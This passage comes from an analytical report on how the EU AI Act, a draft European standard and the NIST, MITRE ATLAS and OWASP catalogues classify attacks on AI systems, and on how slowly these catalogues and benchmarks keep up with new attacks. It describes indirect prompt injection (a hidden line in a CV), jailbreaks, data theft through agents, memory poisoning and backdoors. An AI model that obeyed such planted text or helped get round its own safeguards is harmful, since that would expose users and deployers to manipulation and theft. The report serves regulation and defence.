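Breaching confidentiality is the only new adversarial goal. Model poisoning is another way to pursue goals already covered, and "model evasion" is another name for what adversarial examples do. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, also gained a confidentiality attack. Recital 51 of the proposal gave data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples, and recital 76 of the final Act adds membership inference. Researchers had demonstrated both membership inference and model extraction in 2016, but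 the Commission's 2021 proposal included neither.

The additions predate the 2023 vote. They appear word for word in an opinion that the European Parliament's industry committee wrote in June 2022 (European Parliament, 2022), five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models to the Act, but they added no attack on chatbots or agents to this list.

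The final Act leaves out two of Parliament's phrases. One, about harmful decision-making, might have narrowed the list, since someone can copy a model without affecting any decision, so dropping it probably helped. The other asked that systems that keep learning in use be protected against malicious manipulation of the inputs they learn from, which is how the dictionary attack ruined SpamBayes. The final Act mentions only biased feedback loops there. This omission may matter little, because the emails on which a filter retrains become part of its training data, and the list includes poisoning that data.

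### Trying the wording on later attacks

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out how the Act's requirements apply to tools that use a language model to rank job applications. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white text that tells the model to put this application first. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it easily fits the Act's wording. The applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to instruct the tool, the line alters the tool's output, and ranking a weak candidate first is a mistake.

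If the tool is an agent that can send email, an attacker could instead use the hidden line to request copies of the other CVs. The ranking could be correct, but the theft would still alter how the tool is used. The theft is presumably a confidentiality attack, although the Act doesn't define that term.

A jailbreak is harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter gets the tool to sort applicants by ethnicity, which its developer trained it to refuse. The recruiter is a legitimate user and hardly an "unauthorised third party". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 15 more broadly, as requiring a system to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to get round its safeguards. That is a sensible account of robustness, but the general duty in the fifth paragraph mentions only third parties. The list of attacks is not limited to third parties, so if the tool should have refused,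 the recruiter's prompt is an input designed to cause a mistake.

The list covers model hijacking by poisoning, because the definition of data poisoning doesn't require any error. Adversarial reprogramming fits the list less well, because it leaves training alone and arguably causes no mistake. It is better covered by the general duty to resist third parties' attempts to alter a system's use, since an attacker who turns a photograph classifier into a counting machine has clearly done that. Neither provision covers a company that uses its own emotion-recognition cameras to identify people, because no third party is involved.

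The clearest gap concerns energy-latency attacks. A sponge example need not cause a mistake, so the Act covers it only if it falls under the general duty, and that depends on the meaning of "performance". The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A hiring tool that ranks applicants correctly at thirty times the normal cost still achieves its purpose, but one that becomes too slow to use does not. On this reading, the Act covers attacks that make a system unusable but not those that only make it more expensive to run.

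"Model flaws" could fill almost any of these gaps, but if it covers every weakness, the other four terms are superfluous. A language model arguably has a flaw if it fails to keep instructions apart from data, or if it can be made to write thousands of unnecessary tokens. The European Commission's summary of the attacks in Article 15 leaves the phrase out. The summary is not binding, but the omission suggests that the phrase was never expected to add much to the list.

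The list is wider than the general duty because it includes attacks on confidentiality. Someone who runs membership inference on the hiring tool does not alter its use, outputs or performance. *Regulating AI Agents* describes Article 15 as concerned with interference rather than with theft or copying of the model. This is accurate for the general duty but leaves out the confidentiality attacks that Parliament added.

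A provider may need measures against attacks that are not on the list, because the Act says that the measures must "include" those against the listed attacks. This requirement applies only "where appropriate", so a provider may be able to justify leaving out measures against a listed attack, for example if the training data is public and contains no secrets.

### The draft European standard

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's general wording consistent with a law that covers every kind of AI, but concludes that the Act also needs detailed standards. These are meant to be harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

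The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a heading for each of the five items in the Act's list and a sixth for threats to generative models. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which appears in Article 15. It also broadens some of the Act's terms. Data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system retrieves while in use, and confidentiality attacks include model extraction and the theft of system prompts.

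The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. Its definition involves a small change to a typical input, but the program in adversarial reprogramming could fill nearly the whole image. The draft's definition of model evasion does not limit the size of the change, so it may cover such attacks.

The draft treats new goals unevenly. It has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the Act's five items, but its section on generative models has no such divisions and takes up about a page. The measures have no heading for availability, even though the draft counts a loss of availability as a cybersecurity incident. The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, so it does not cover the theft of an account key. NIST's taxonomy does not cover it either.

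A provider following the draft would also have to identify the vulnerabilities and threats relevant to its own system. This duty is probably the better safeguard against attacks that nobody has listed, because it applies whether or not an attack has been named. But a small firm working from the headings might miss attacks that a specialist might think of, such as sponge examples.

Nobody can rely on the draft yet. CEN's project record, *prEN 18282* (2026), lists a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, with a formal vote to follow. A second CEN record lists the draft as not harmonised under the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC warn that it may change without notice.

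### The postponement

The EU postponed the requirements, citing the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 15 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems. It did not change the wording of Article 15.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
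|---|---|---|
| Those in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The wording that the industry committee proposed in June 2022 will be five and a half years old by the first of the new dates.

Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without complying with Article 15. The exemption gives providers a reason not to redesign an old tool to resist a new attack, because the redesign might bring the whole tool under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must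 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also restates in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Some providers may therefore comply with Article 15(5) mainly through the Cyber Resilience Act.

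### Attacks named elsewhere in the Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, their providers have had to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Recital 115 lists dangers to consider, including accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures.

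Article 15(5) names none of these, though model theft overlaps with confidentiality attacks. "Circumvention of safety measures" is very close to NIST's misuse enablement, but it appears only in a recital. A recital helps courts interpret a duty but does not create one. The Act therefore gives a company that develops a language model clearer notice that jailbreaks matter than it gives a company that builds a hiring tool on that model.

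The Omnibus takes another approach to misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition can apply to a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Official Journal of the European Union gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

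These rules are defined by the output they forbid rather than by a type of attack, so they cover models that never had any restrictions, which NIST's 2025 definition of misuse leaves out. This works only because legislators agreed on exactly which output to forbid. They could hardly write a separate prohibition for every harmful text a chatbot might produce.

### Naming attacks or describing them

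The reasons for naming attacks in a law are mainly practical. An inspector can ask to see a provider's measures against data poisoning, whereas a provider can claim that almost any reasonable security programme meets a general duty of resilience. Named attacks also help people plan how to comply. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) converts Articles 9 to 15 into a list of risks for providers to check, and finds the broadest range in Article 15. Naming attacks can also extend what the law covers. Without Parliament's addition, it would have been hard to apply Article 15(5) to an attacker who quietly extracted training data.

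However, a list of named attacks becomes outdated. When legislators reopened the Act in 2026, three years after researchers had named indirect prompt injection, they left the list unchanged. The general duty, which is older than the list's final form, covers that attack without naming it. A list may also encourage providers to address only the attacks on it, even though the word "include" in the law means that the list is not exhaustive.

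A drawback of general wording is that someone else has to decide what it means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains robustness in terms of unintended changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an attacker causes them. A provider who relied on that explanation would prepare for evasion and poisoning but could reasonably overlook an attack that only raised electricity costs. The provider might not learn that a regulator disagreed until the tool was on the market.

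The Act already combines the two methods, but its list of attacks is slower to change than some other lists. The Omnibus adds an annex of AI system types, including "Agentic AI", for use in approving the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Commission can amend this annex as technology advances, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. It has no such power over the attacks in Article 15(5). It can issue guidelines on the Article, but adding a sixth item to the list would take another amending law.

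## How attack catalogues are built and revised

NIST, MITRE and OWASP, unlike the EU's legislators, can revise their catalogues whenever they choose. The three organizations differ in how they find attacks and in what evidence they require before adding one.

### Principles first or cases first

A researcher can derive a taxonomy's classes from principles, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability, and then check whether real attacks fit them. These classes may have room for an attack that nobody has tried yet, though the attack may fit them badly. A researcher can also collect attacks first and group them into classes by what they have in common. Those classes fit the collected attacks well but may have no place for the next one.

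Many taxonomies are more casual than either. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. By their count, the researchers had grouped cases in 27 papers, derived their classes in 19, relied on intuition in 24 and done something else in three. Thirty of the papers did not identify a method, so some of these judgements are guesses. Nickerson and colleagues then proposed a method that combines grouping and deriving:

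1. Decide who will use the taxonomy and why, and choose a general property from which every dimension must follow.
2. Set conditions for stopping.
3. Either examine some cases and group their features into dimensions, or propose dimensions from existing knowledge and look for cases that fit.
4. Revise the taxonomy and check the conditions. If any of them fails, repeat step 3 with whichever approach now seems more useful.

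Under one definition, a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, and every object has exactly one value in each. NIST's index lists prompt injection under several goals, which breaks this rule unless each use of prompt injection counts as a separate attack.

Suppose a researcher wants to show defenders how attacks harm a learning system, and starts with three cases.

| Round | Attack | Stage | Harm | Change to the taxonomy |
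|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Training | System unusable | Both dimensions are new |
| 1 | Reworded spam | Use | Chosen errors | New values for stage and harm |
| 1 | Backdoor | Training | Chosen errors | None |
| 2 | Membership inference | Use | Secrecy lost | New value for harm |
| 3 | Model extraction | Use | Secrecy lost | None |

The researcher can't stop after round 2, because that round added a value. Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective stopping conditions, including that the last round did not add, merge or split any dimension or value, that every value applies to at least one object, and that the researcher has examined all the objects or a representative sample. They also list five subjective conditions: the taxonomy should be concise, detailed enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

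Round 3 could meet all of these conditions, but it would no longer meet them once someone invented adversarial reprogramming, which causes none of the three harms. Attackers keep devising new attacks, so a sample that was representative one year may not be the next. The method covers when to publish a taxonomy of attacks, but not when to stop maintaining it.

The eight conditions also miss changes to definitions, which are common. If the researcher stretched "system unusable" to cover a sponge example that only makes the system slow, the table would keep the same dimensions and values, and the round would count as having changed nothing. Nickerson and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so a maintainer could add a condition that no definition has changed.

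Every value in a taxonomy must apply to at least one attack, but a combination of values may have none. An empty combination can reveal a gap that a plain list of known attacks would not show. For example, Biggio and Roli's table had no availability attacks that used only test data, and sponge examples later filled that gap.

### Coding attacks on agents

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues applied both approaches to attacks on AI agents in their November 2026 survey, *Agents of Chaos*. They screened 186 sources and kept 98, including papers, security advisories and incident reports. Working from the bottom up, they recorded how each attack influences an agent and grouped related processes into eight classes. They then reviewed the classes from the top down for consistency.

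| Class | Distinct attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Attacks through tools and their descriptions | 70 | 21 |
| Poisoning of memory or retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Attacks that spread between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Backdoors with a trigger | 19 | 14 |
| Attacks on computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Malicious add-ons and other supply-chain attacks | 51 | 17 |
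| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

The total of 284 attacks depends on the rule for telling one attack from another. Truong-Le and colleagues count two attacks as different if they differ in mechanism or in features such as how the attacker gets in or what triggers the attack, but not if they differ only in objective or effect. The planted email that asks for a silly title, stolen contracts, deleted invitations or false bank details would therefore be one attack with four objectives. The version that saves an instruction to the assistant's memory would be a separate attack, because it takes effect only when the assistant recalls the instruction.

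The attacker's objective has its own field, separate from the class. Of the 70 attacks through tools, 52 aim at an unauthorised action, and 15 of the 34 memory attacks aim at lasting control. When attackers adopt a new goal, the maintainers only need to add a value to that field, without changing the eight classes. In a taxonomy with goals at the top, a new goal may force maintainers to rearrange everything below. However, a new mechanism would cause similar trouble in this catalogue. The objectives are also coarse, since "unauthorised action" could describe both deleting invitations and paying a fraudster.

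Some classes look less like mechanisms than others, since computer-use and coding agents are types of agent and a supply chain is a route. Truong-Le and colleagues try to handle this by assigning an attack to such a class only when the agent type or route is decisive. Two coders disagreed about a backdoor that took effect while an agent was using a tool. One chose the tool class because the bad behaviour appeared there, and the other chose the backdoor class. In a third step, which the survey calls resolution, the attack was assigned to the backdoor class because the backdoor caused the compromise.

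How often did the coders agree before anyone settled their disputes? On the 159 attacks that both had recorded and fully classified, they chose the same class 125 times, or 78.6 per cent. Some agreement would happen by chance, and the statistic κ allows for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. The survey gives a κ of 0.75, which is respectable for eight classes and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 15 per cent of the time.

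The coders agreed much less about which attacks existed. One recorded 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared in both sets. Howard and Longstaff wanted a classification to give the same result no matter who does the sorting. These coders nearly met that standard when sorting attacks into classes, but not when dividing the literature into separate attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues report this disagreement and warn that their counts describe the literature, not how common the attacks are.

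### NIST's editions

NIST builds its taxonomy mainly from published research and issues it in editions. Its first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, October 2019), arranged attacks, defences and consequences in a hierarchy. Four of the five authors worked for MITRE. NIST invited comments until 30 January 2020, and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still reviewing them that December. NIST never finalised the draft and replaced it with a new one in March 2023.

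Oprea and Vassilev based this draft on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They did not aim to cover everything, because a search for papers from 2021 and 2022 alone had returned more than 5,000. NIST invited comments until 30 September 2023 and asked about the latest attacks, the defences likely to last, trends in AI technology and terms that needed standardising.

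The final edition appeared in January 2024 with two more authors and a fourth attacker goal, abuse, that was not in the draft. NIST's document history lists no second draft, so the public apparently had no chance to comment on the new category before it became final. Public comment on a draft can identify missing attacks, but it doesn't test the categories added in response.

The next edition came in March 2025, about 14 months later. NIST replaced the file in April to correct the authors' affiliations. In June it announced that it had found an error in the front matter and would deal with it in a future update. In early December 2026, NIST's page for the edition listed no successor, although NIST had promised regular updates in the 2023 draft. Editions give readers a fixed text to cite, which suits laws and standards, but a known mistake may have to wait for the next edition.

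### Submissions to ATLAS

ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are broad aims. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, so most of the tactics were older than the attacks grouped under them. Since then MITRE has revised ATLAS piece by piece, adding techniques and case studies, many of them from outside contributors.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
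|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The first row comes from MITRE (2021) and the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The third comes from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, a software vendor's page about version 5.4.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from another vendor, dates that version to February 2026 and gives a total of 84 techniques by November 2025. MITRE has kept adding to ATLAS since, so today's total is probably higher.

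The table's growth depends partly on who contributes to it, so it does not measure growth in attacks. The September 2025 release, for example, added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques for agents, all developed with one security company, Zenity. If Zenity had specialised in something else, that release might have looked quite different.

Anyone can submit a case study, and the website checks the file against a schema that specifies the fields a case study must have. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, a copy of the project's documentation, this check can reveal errors in the file. It can't establish whether the attack happened, so people still have to judge the evidence.

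MITRE sped up its work on ATLAS in 2026, when Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced monthly releases, new ways to submit material and a process for responding quickly to major events. They thank 16 contributing companies, including five banks and several security firms. These companies see many attacks, but probably more on corporate systems than on, say, schools or individuals.

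The investigation of the OpenClaw agent was the first rapid-response report. MITRE (2026) published it on 9 February, 15 days after the earliest of its four cases and six days after the latest, and identified seven new techniques. In one case, researchers shared a poisoned add-on through a public registry and exploited flaws there to make it look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. When attacks can spread this fast, a report that takes two weeks is much more useful to defenders than a yearly edition, though it leaves less time to check whether the new techniques deserve separate entries.

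### OWASP's ranking

OWASP relies on volunteers to choose and rank risks. For its first list on language-model applications, in 2023, they wrote up 43 candidate threats, cut these to ten through rounds of voting, and put the result out for review. The December 2025 list on agentic applications also went through a release candidate and review by an expert board.

OWASP's limit of ten entries makes its list harder to revise than the other two catalogues. MITRE can add an 85th technique without changing the other 84, but OWASP can add a new risk only if another is removed or two are merged. Its entry on unbounded consumption, for example, combines denial of service and the copying of models. OWASP avoided the problem for agents by starting a separate list.

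A vote is also not the same as evidence, because an expert may vote for a risk either because it has hurt many companies or because it seems likely to. Both are sensible reasons in a guide to priorities, but a reader who sees only the final order can't tell which reason counted more.

### Six kinds of revision

Adding an entry is only one way to revise a catalogue. The table gives an example of each kind of change. The two ATT&CK examples are from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

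| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding a leaf, an entry at the lowest level | ATLAS, 2025: triggered prompt injection joins the direct and indirect kinds |
| Adding a top-level goal | NIST, 2024: abuse joins availability, integrity and privacy |
| Renaming | ATLAS, 2025: "LLM Plugin Compromise" becomes "AI Agent Tool Invocation" |
| Merging | ATT&CK, 2026: for industrial systems, default credentials and hardcoded credentials come under one technique, "Insecure Credentials" |
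| Splitting | ATT&CK, 2026: "Defense Evasion" becomes "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" |
| Moving | NIST, 2025: malicious links delivered by indirect prompt injection go from abuse to integrity |

Old records stay largely accurate when a taxonomy gains a new leaf category. An incident that a company filed under prompt injection is still prompt injection, although a more exact label may now exist. Adding a new goal can make old records wrong, because somebody may have filed an attack under integrity only for lack of a better category.

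Renaming an entry can change what it seems to cover. "LLM Plugin Compromise" describes something going wrong, whereas agents routinely invoke tools for their owners. When NIST replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement," it changed the definition as well.

Splitting a category causes the most work. ATT&CK v19 splits "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which covers attackers who blend in with normal activity, and "Defense Impairment", which covers those who disable or disrupt security tools (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). The two categories differ in the attacker's intent, and some techniques appear under both. Suppose a company filed 40 incidents under "Defense Evasion" last year and this year files 25 under "Stealth" and 20 under "Defense Impairment". The total is 45, but if eight incidents are filed under both, the company had only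 37. To compare the years properly, someone has to reread the old incidents or count each new one once.

Stable identifiers help with most of these changes. A detection rule that refers to a technique by its number still points to the right entry after the technique is renamed. For larger changes, MITRE marks an ATT&CK entry "revoked" if another entry has replaced it and "deprecated" if it has been retired without a replacement. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable list of changes, which a program can use to send anyone looking for the old "Hardcoded Credentials" technique to its new place.

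No program can do the same for a split, because the list doesn't record which half an old incident belongs in. The identifier TA0005 used to belong to "Defense Evasion" and now belongs to "Stealth", so an old report that cites it seems to describe something narrower than its author meant. Readers also need to know which version a report used, and MITRE's *Version History* links to earlier versions of ATT&CK for this purpose.

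Keeping retired entries also makes them easier to restore. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11; the current version is 20.

### How much evidence an entry needs

ATT&CK sets a high threshold for including an attack. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", which gives defenders good reason to take each entry seriously. But an attack can qualify only after a victim has noticed it and told others, so attacks that victims rarely detect, such as membership inference through ordinary queries, might never be included.

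ATLAS accepts weaker evidence and, since September 2025, has labelled it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. Several attacks from earlier sections show how these definitions might apply:

| Attack | Strongest evidence | Likely level |
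|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reprogramming | Experiments on downloaded models | Feasible |
| Sponge examples | Slowed Microsoft's commercial translator | Demonstrated |
| EchoLeak's planted email | Researchers' attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstrated |
| LLMjacking | Thieves ran up real bills | Realized |

A catalogue with a low threshold for inclusion and no labels would list reprogramming beside LLMjacking, suggesting that a company should worry equally about both. With labels, a bank's security team can filter for attacks that criminals use, while a developer designing a system to last ten years can look at attacks that might come next. The lower levels are more useful to the developer, since designing against an attack is usually cheaper than rebuilding a system after one.

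MITRE's labels are crude because they record the strongest evidence for a technique, not how often anyone uses it. A technique with one confirmed theft gets the same label as one with 10,000. The labels also need updating, because a technique stays "feasible" until somebody reports a real case and MITRE changes the label.

The levels in the OpenClaw report are easy to misread. MITRE calls its four cases incidents, but researchers found or staged all of them. It rates most of the techniques as demonstrated, which fits these cases, but it rates a few as realized, including exfiltration through an agent's tools. MITRE assigns levels to techniques, not to individual cases, so the "realized" rating reflects use elsewhere. A reader could easily conclude from it that criminals had already stolen data through OpenClaw.

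## How far catalogues and benchmarks trail published attacks

A catalogue's lag is the time between an attack's first public demonstration and its addition to the catalogue. The table gives the earliest dated entry in a published release from NIST, MITRE or OWASP. Most lags are upper limits, because an undated entry may be older or only the year of the demonstration is certain.

| Adversarial goal | First demonstration | Earliest dated entry | Lag in months |
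|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 2016 | ATLAS, probably by October 2021 | At most 69 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 2016 | ATLAS, probably by October 2021 | At most 69 |
| Making an unchanged model do another task | 2018 | None found | At least 95 so far |
| Making a model use more time or energy | June 2020 | ATLAS, probably by October 2021 | At most 16 |
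| Hiding a second task in a model by poisoning | 2021 | None found | At least 59 so far |
| Getting round a chatbot's refusals | 2023 or earlier | OWASP, August 2023 | At most 7 from the papers of 2023 |
| Directing someone else's model through planted text | 2023 | OWASP, August 2023 | At most 7 |
| Running models on a stolen account | May 2024 | ATT&CK, September 2024 | 4 |
| Controlling an agent through its memory | 2024 | OWASP, February 2025 | At most 13 |

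An average of these lags would be misleading because it would leave out the two attacks that have no entry yet, whose lags are still growing. The choice of catalogues also matters, since Microsoft's taxonomy listed one of the two, adversarial reprogramming, within about a year and a half. The other, model hijacking, arguably needs no entry of its own because NIST and MITRE both cover poisoning, the method it uses.

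### Dating an attack and its entry

The memory row measures the lag from AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, to OWASP's February 2025 list of threats to agents, which names memory poisoning. The lag would be at least 14 months if it were measured from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 list of threats, which already included lasting control of a system. If only a full test on a working email assistant counted, the starting point might be Microsoft's case study of April 2025, two months after OWASP's list, and there would be no lag. For stolen accounts, the starting date is that of Sysdig's report, although the thieves must have begun earlier.

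The date of an entry can be just as uncertain. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, numbers techniques from zero and dates the first few to May 2021. ATLAS had 30 techniques by October 2021. If MITRE numbers them in order, those 30 included number 24, which covers model extraction and membership inference, and number 29, which covers denial of service. Model extraction and membership inference would have an earlier date if drafts counted, because NIST's draft of October 2019 covered both.

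The lag for sponge examples depends heavily on what counts as an entry. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers inputs that force a system to do a lot of useless computing, so on a broad view ATLAS probably had an entry within 16 months of the first paper. NIST's index has a class for energy-latency attacks, but NIST only introduced the index in March 2025, 57 months after the paper. ATLAS now also has a narrower entry, *Resource-Intensive Queries*, which mentions sponge examples by name. Kiribuchi and colleagues did not use this entry when they matched attacks to ATLAS in June 2025, although they used similarly narrow entries for other attacks. MITRE therefore probably added it later, at least 60 months after the paper.

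The narrower entry is one of three under MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*. Of the other two, one covers floods of simple queries and the other covers prompts that make an agent waste resources. Catalogues can add new attacks under old entries this way, and a reader who checks only the parent entry's creation date would miss them.

Release schedules add further delay. MITRE created the ATT&CK entry for stolen model access on 25 September 2024, but its version history dates the next release to 31 October. Most readers probably saw the entry only then, more than five months after Sysdig's report. MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK about every six months, so an attack reported just after a release may take that long to appear even if MITRE accepts it at once.

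### What ATLAS was missing

Two comparisons from 2025 looked for gaps in ATLAS directly. Kiribuchi and colleagues could not match five of their attacks to it:

- attribute inference
- property inference
- prompt stealing, in which an attacker works out a prompt from what the model produced
- adversarial fine-tuning, in which further training makes a model behave harmfully
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by reading neighbouring rows over and over

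Only some of these omissions are goals. Property inference is one, but Rowhammer is a method that an attacker could use to damage a model or weaken its safeguards.

The guide also lists adversarial fine-tuning as missing from NIST's taxonomy, but NIST's 2025 text describes retraining a model so that it stops refusing. Only the index lacks an entry for it. A comparison that relies on an index can therefore wrongly report an attack as missing.

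The ATLAS release of September 2025 closed none of the five gaps. MITRE's 15 additions covered subjects such as an agent's memory, its configuration and the data it can reach. By April 2026, a MITRE project that began in 2024 had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter do not name these in their announcement, so it is unconfirmed whether they close any of the five gaps.

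Comparisons also go out of date. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for coverage of multiple agents and tools. Three months earlier, MITRE had added techniques for stealing data through an agent's tools. The rating may be fair for attacks that spread from one agent to another, but not for tools.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) made the other comparison in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They searched research papers and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found 26 attack scenarios that were not in ATLAS, 12 from the database and 14 from papers.

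Foundjem and colleagues' table describes the 26 scenarios using the names of existing ATLAS techniques, so ATLAS already had categories for these attacks and lacked only the case studies. For instance, the table lists two papers on copying models under the ATLAS technique for extracting a model through its query interface. Foundjem and colleagues themselves suggest using the 26 scenarios as case studies. The copy of ATLAS they searched had 26 case studies of its own, and the September 2025 release had 33, so some of the gap may have closed before they published.

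A few of the 12 incidents are also doubtful as attacks on machine learning. In one, a thief stole $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain code, by exploiting a flaw in the code. In another, fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice and rob a bank, but they did not attack a model.

### An audit of the benchmarks

A catalogue may list an attack that nobody tests for. Developers often measure a model's resistance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of attacks and scoring rules. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, asked which kinds of attack the public benchmarks leave out.

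The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract every attack on a deployed language model from 932 papers dated 2023 to early 2026. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. The researchers merged duplicates and different names for the same attack into 2,521 groups, then sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Of those leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers wrote the other 106 to cover attacks that seemed possible or that other security literature described, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

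They then placed every leaf in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's targets, taken from STRIDE, a standard list of threats to software. An attack counts as safety bypass if a model writes malware for the attacker, and as system hijacking if an agent runs the malware. The six columns are the defences an attack gets past. An attack in the obfuscation column, for example, disguises a request so that an input filter misses it, while one in the persuasion column uses argument to get past a model's safety training.

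The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and marks the cells that three main benchmarks test. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether planted text can hijack agents.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio and video | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
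| System hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or four if partial coverage doesn't count. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks through a model's internals.

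The six covered cells make up 25 per cent of the grid but contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves, or 81 per cent. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may have few leaves only because researchers have neglected it. That is reasonable, but it gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as a cell with 125. The finding that the bottom row is untested is more robust than the 25 per cent figure, because it would still hold if they had drawn the grid differently, whereas the percentage would change.

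The grid's cell for stealing information through planted text has no leaves, yet two benchmarks test such attacks, and InjecAgent has 544 cases of them. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's email assistant, also worked this way. Iyer and colleagues call the empty cell a gap in their collection of papers. But the benchmarks also come from published papers, so such attacks may have been sorted under system hijacking instead.

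Some of the audit's summaries also do not match its tables. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two, and only HarmBench shares none with the others. Between late 2023 and early 2026, safety bypass fell from 92 to 74 per cent of attack groups, while system hijacking rose from 5 to 16 per cent. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the gap in testing may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing categories, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover part of them.

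The conclusion says that service disruption has the highest rate of new attacks, and this is wrong as well. The audit's own table puts it third:

| Category | Mentions | Distinct attacks | New attacks | New, as a share of mentions | New, as a share of distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with how a model generates text | 82 | 62 | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |
| Disclosure of information | 101 | 84 | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
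| Service disruption | 134 | 103 | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 472 | 267 | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 | 1,350 | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Methods of finding attacks | 2,465 | 492 | 270 | 11.0% | 55% |

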